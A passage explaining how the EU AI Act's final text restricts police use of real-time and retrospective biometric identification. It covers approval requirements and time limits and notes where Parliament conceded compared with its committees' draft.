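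The Act also sets conditions for each use. Police need prior approval from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if approval is refused. They must assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, and nobody may make a decision that harms a person legally based on the system's output alone. Police can use the exceptions only if their country's law allows it, and each member state may set stricter rules or keep a complete ban.

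These safeguards address part of Breyer's objection, since they prevent police from running a general search for everyone on a wanted list. But a camera used to find one person must still scan everybody else. This ban also doesn't cover private operators, because the negotiators restored the Commission's limitation to law enforcement, which makes the final Act weaker on that point than the committees' text.

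Parliament also conceded on searches of recorded footage. Its text had prohibited them without a court's approval, but the final Act treats them as a high-risk use. Police searching for a particular suspect can ask for approval up to 48 hours after they start, and an administrative authority can give it in place of a court. They need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. The final Act thus permits both live identification and identification from recorded footage, which Rooken had opposed.
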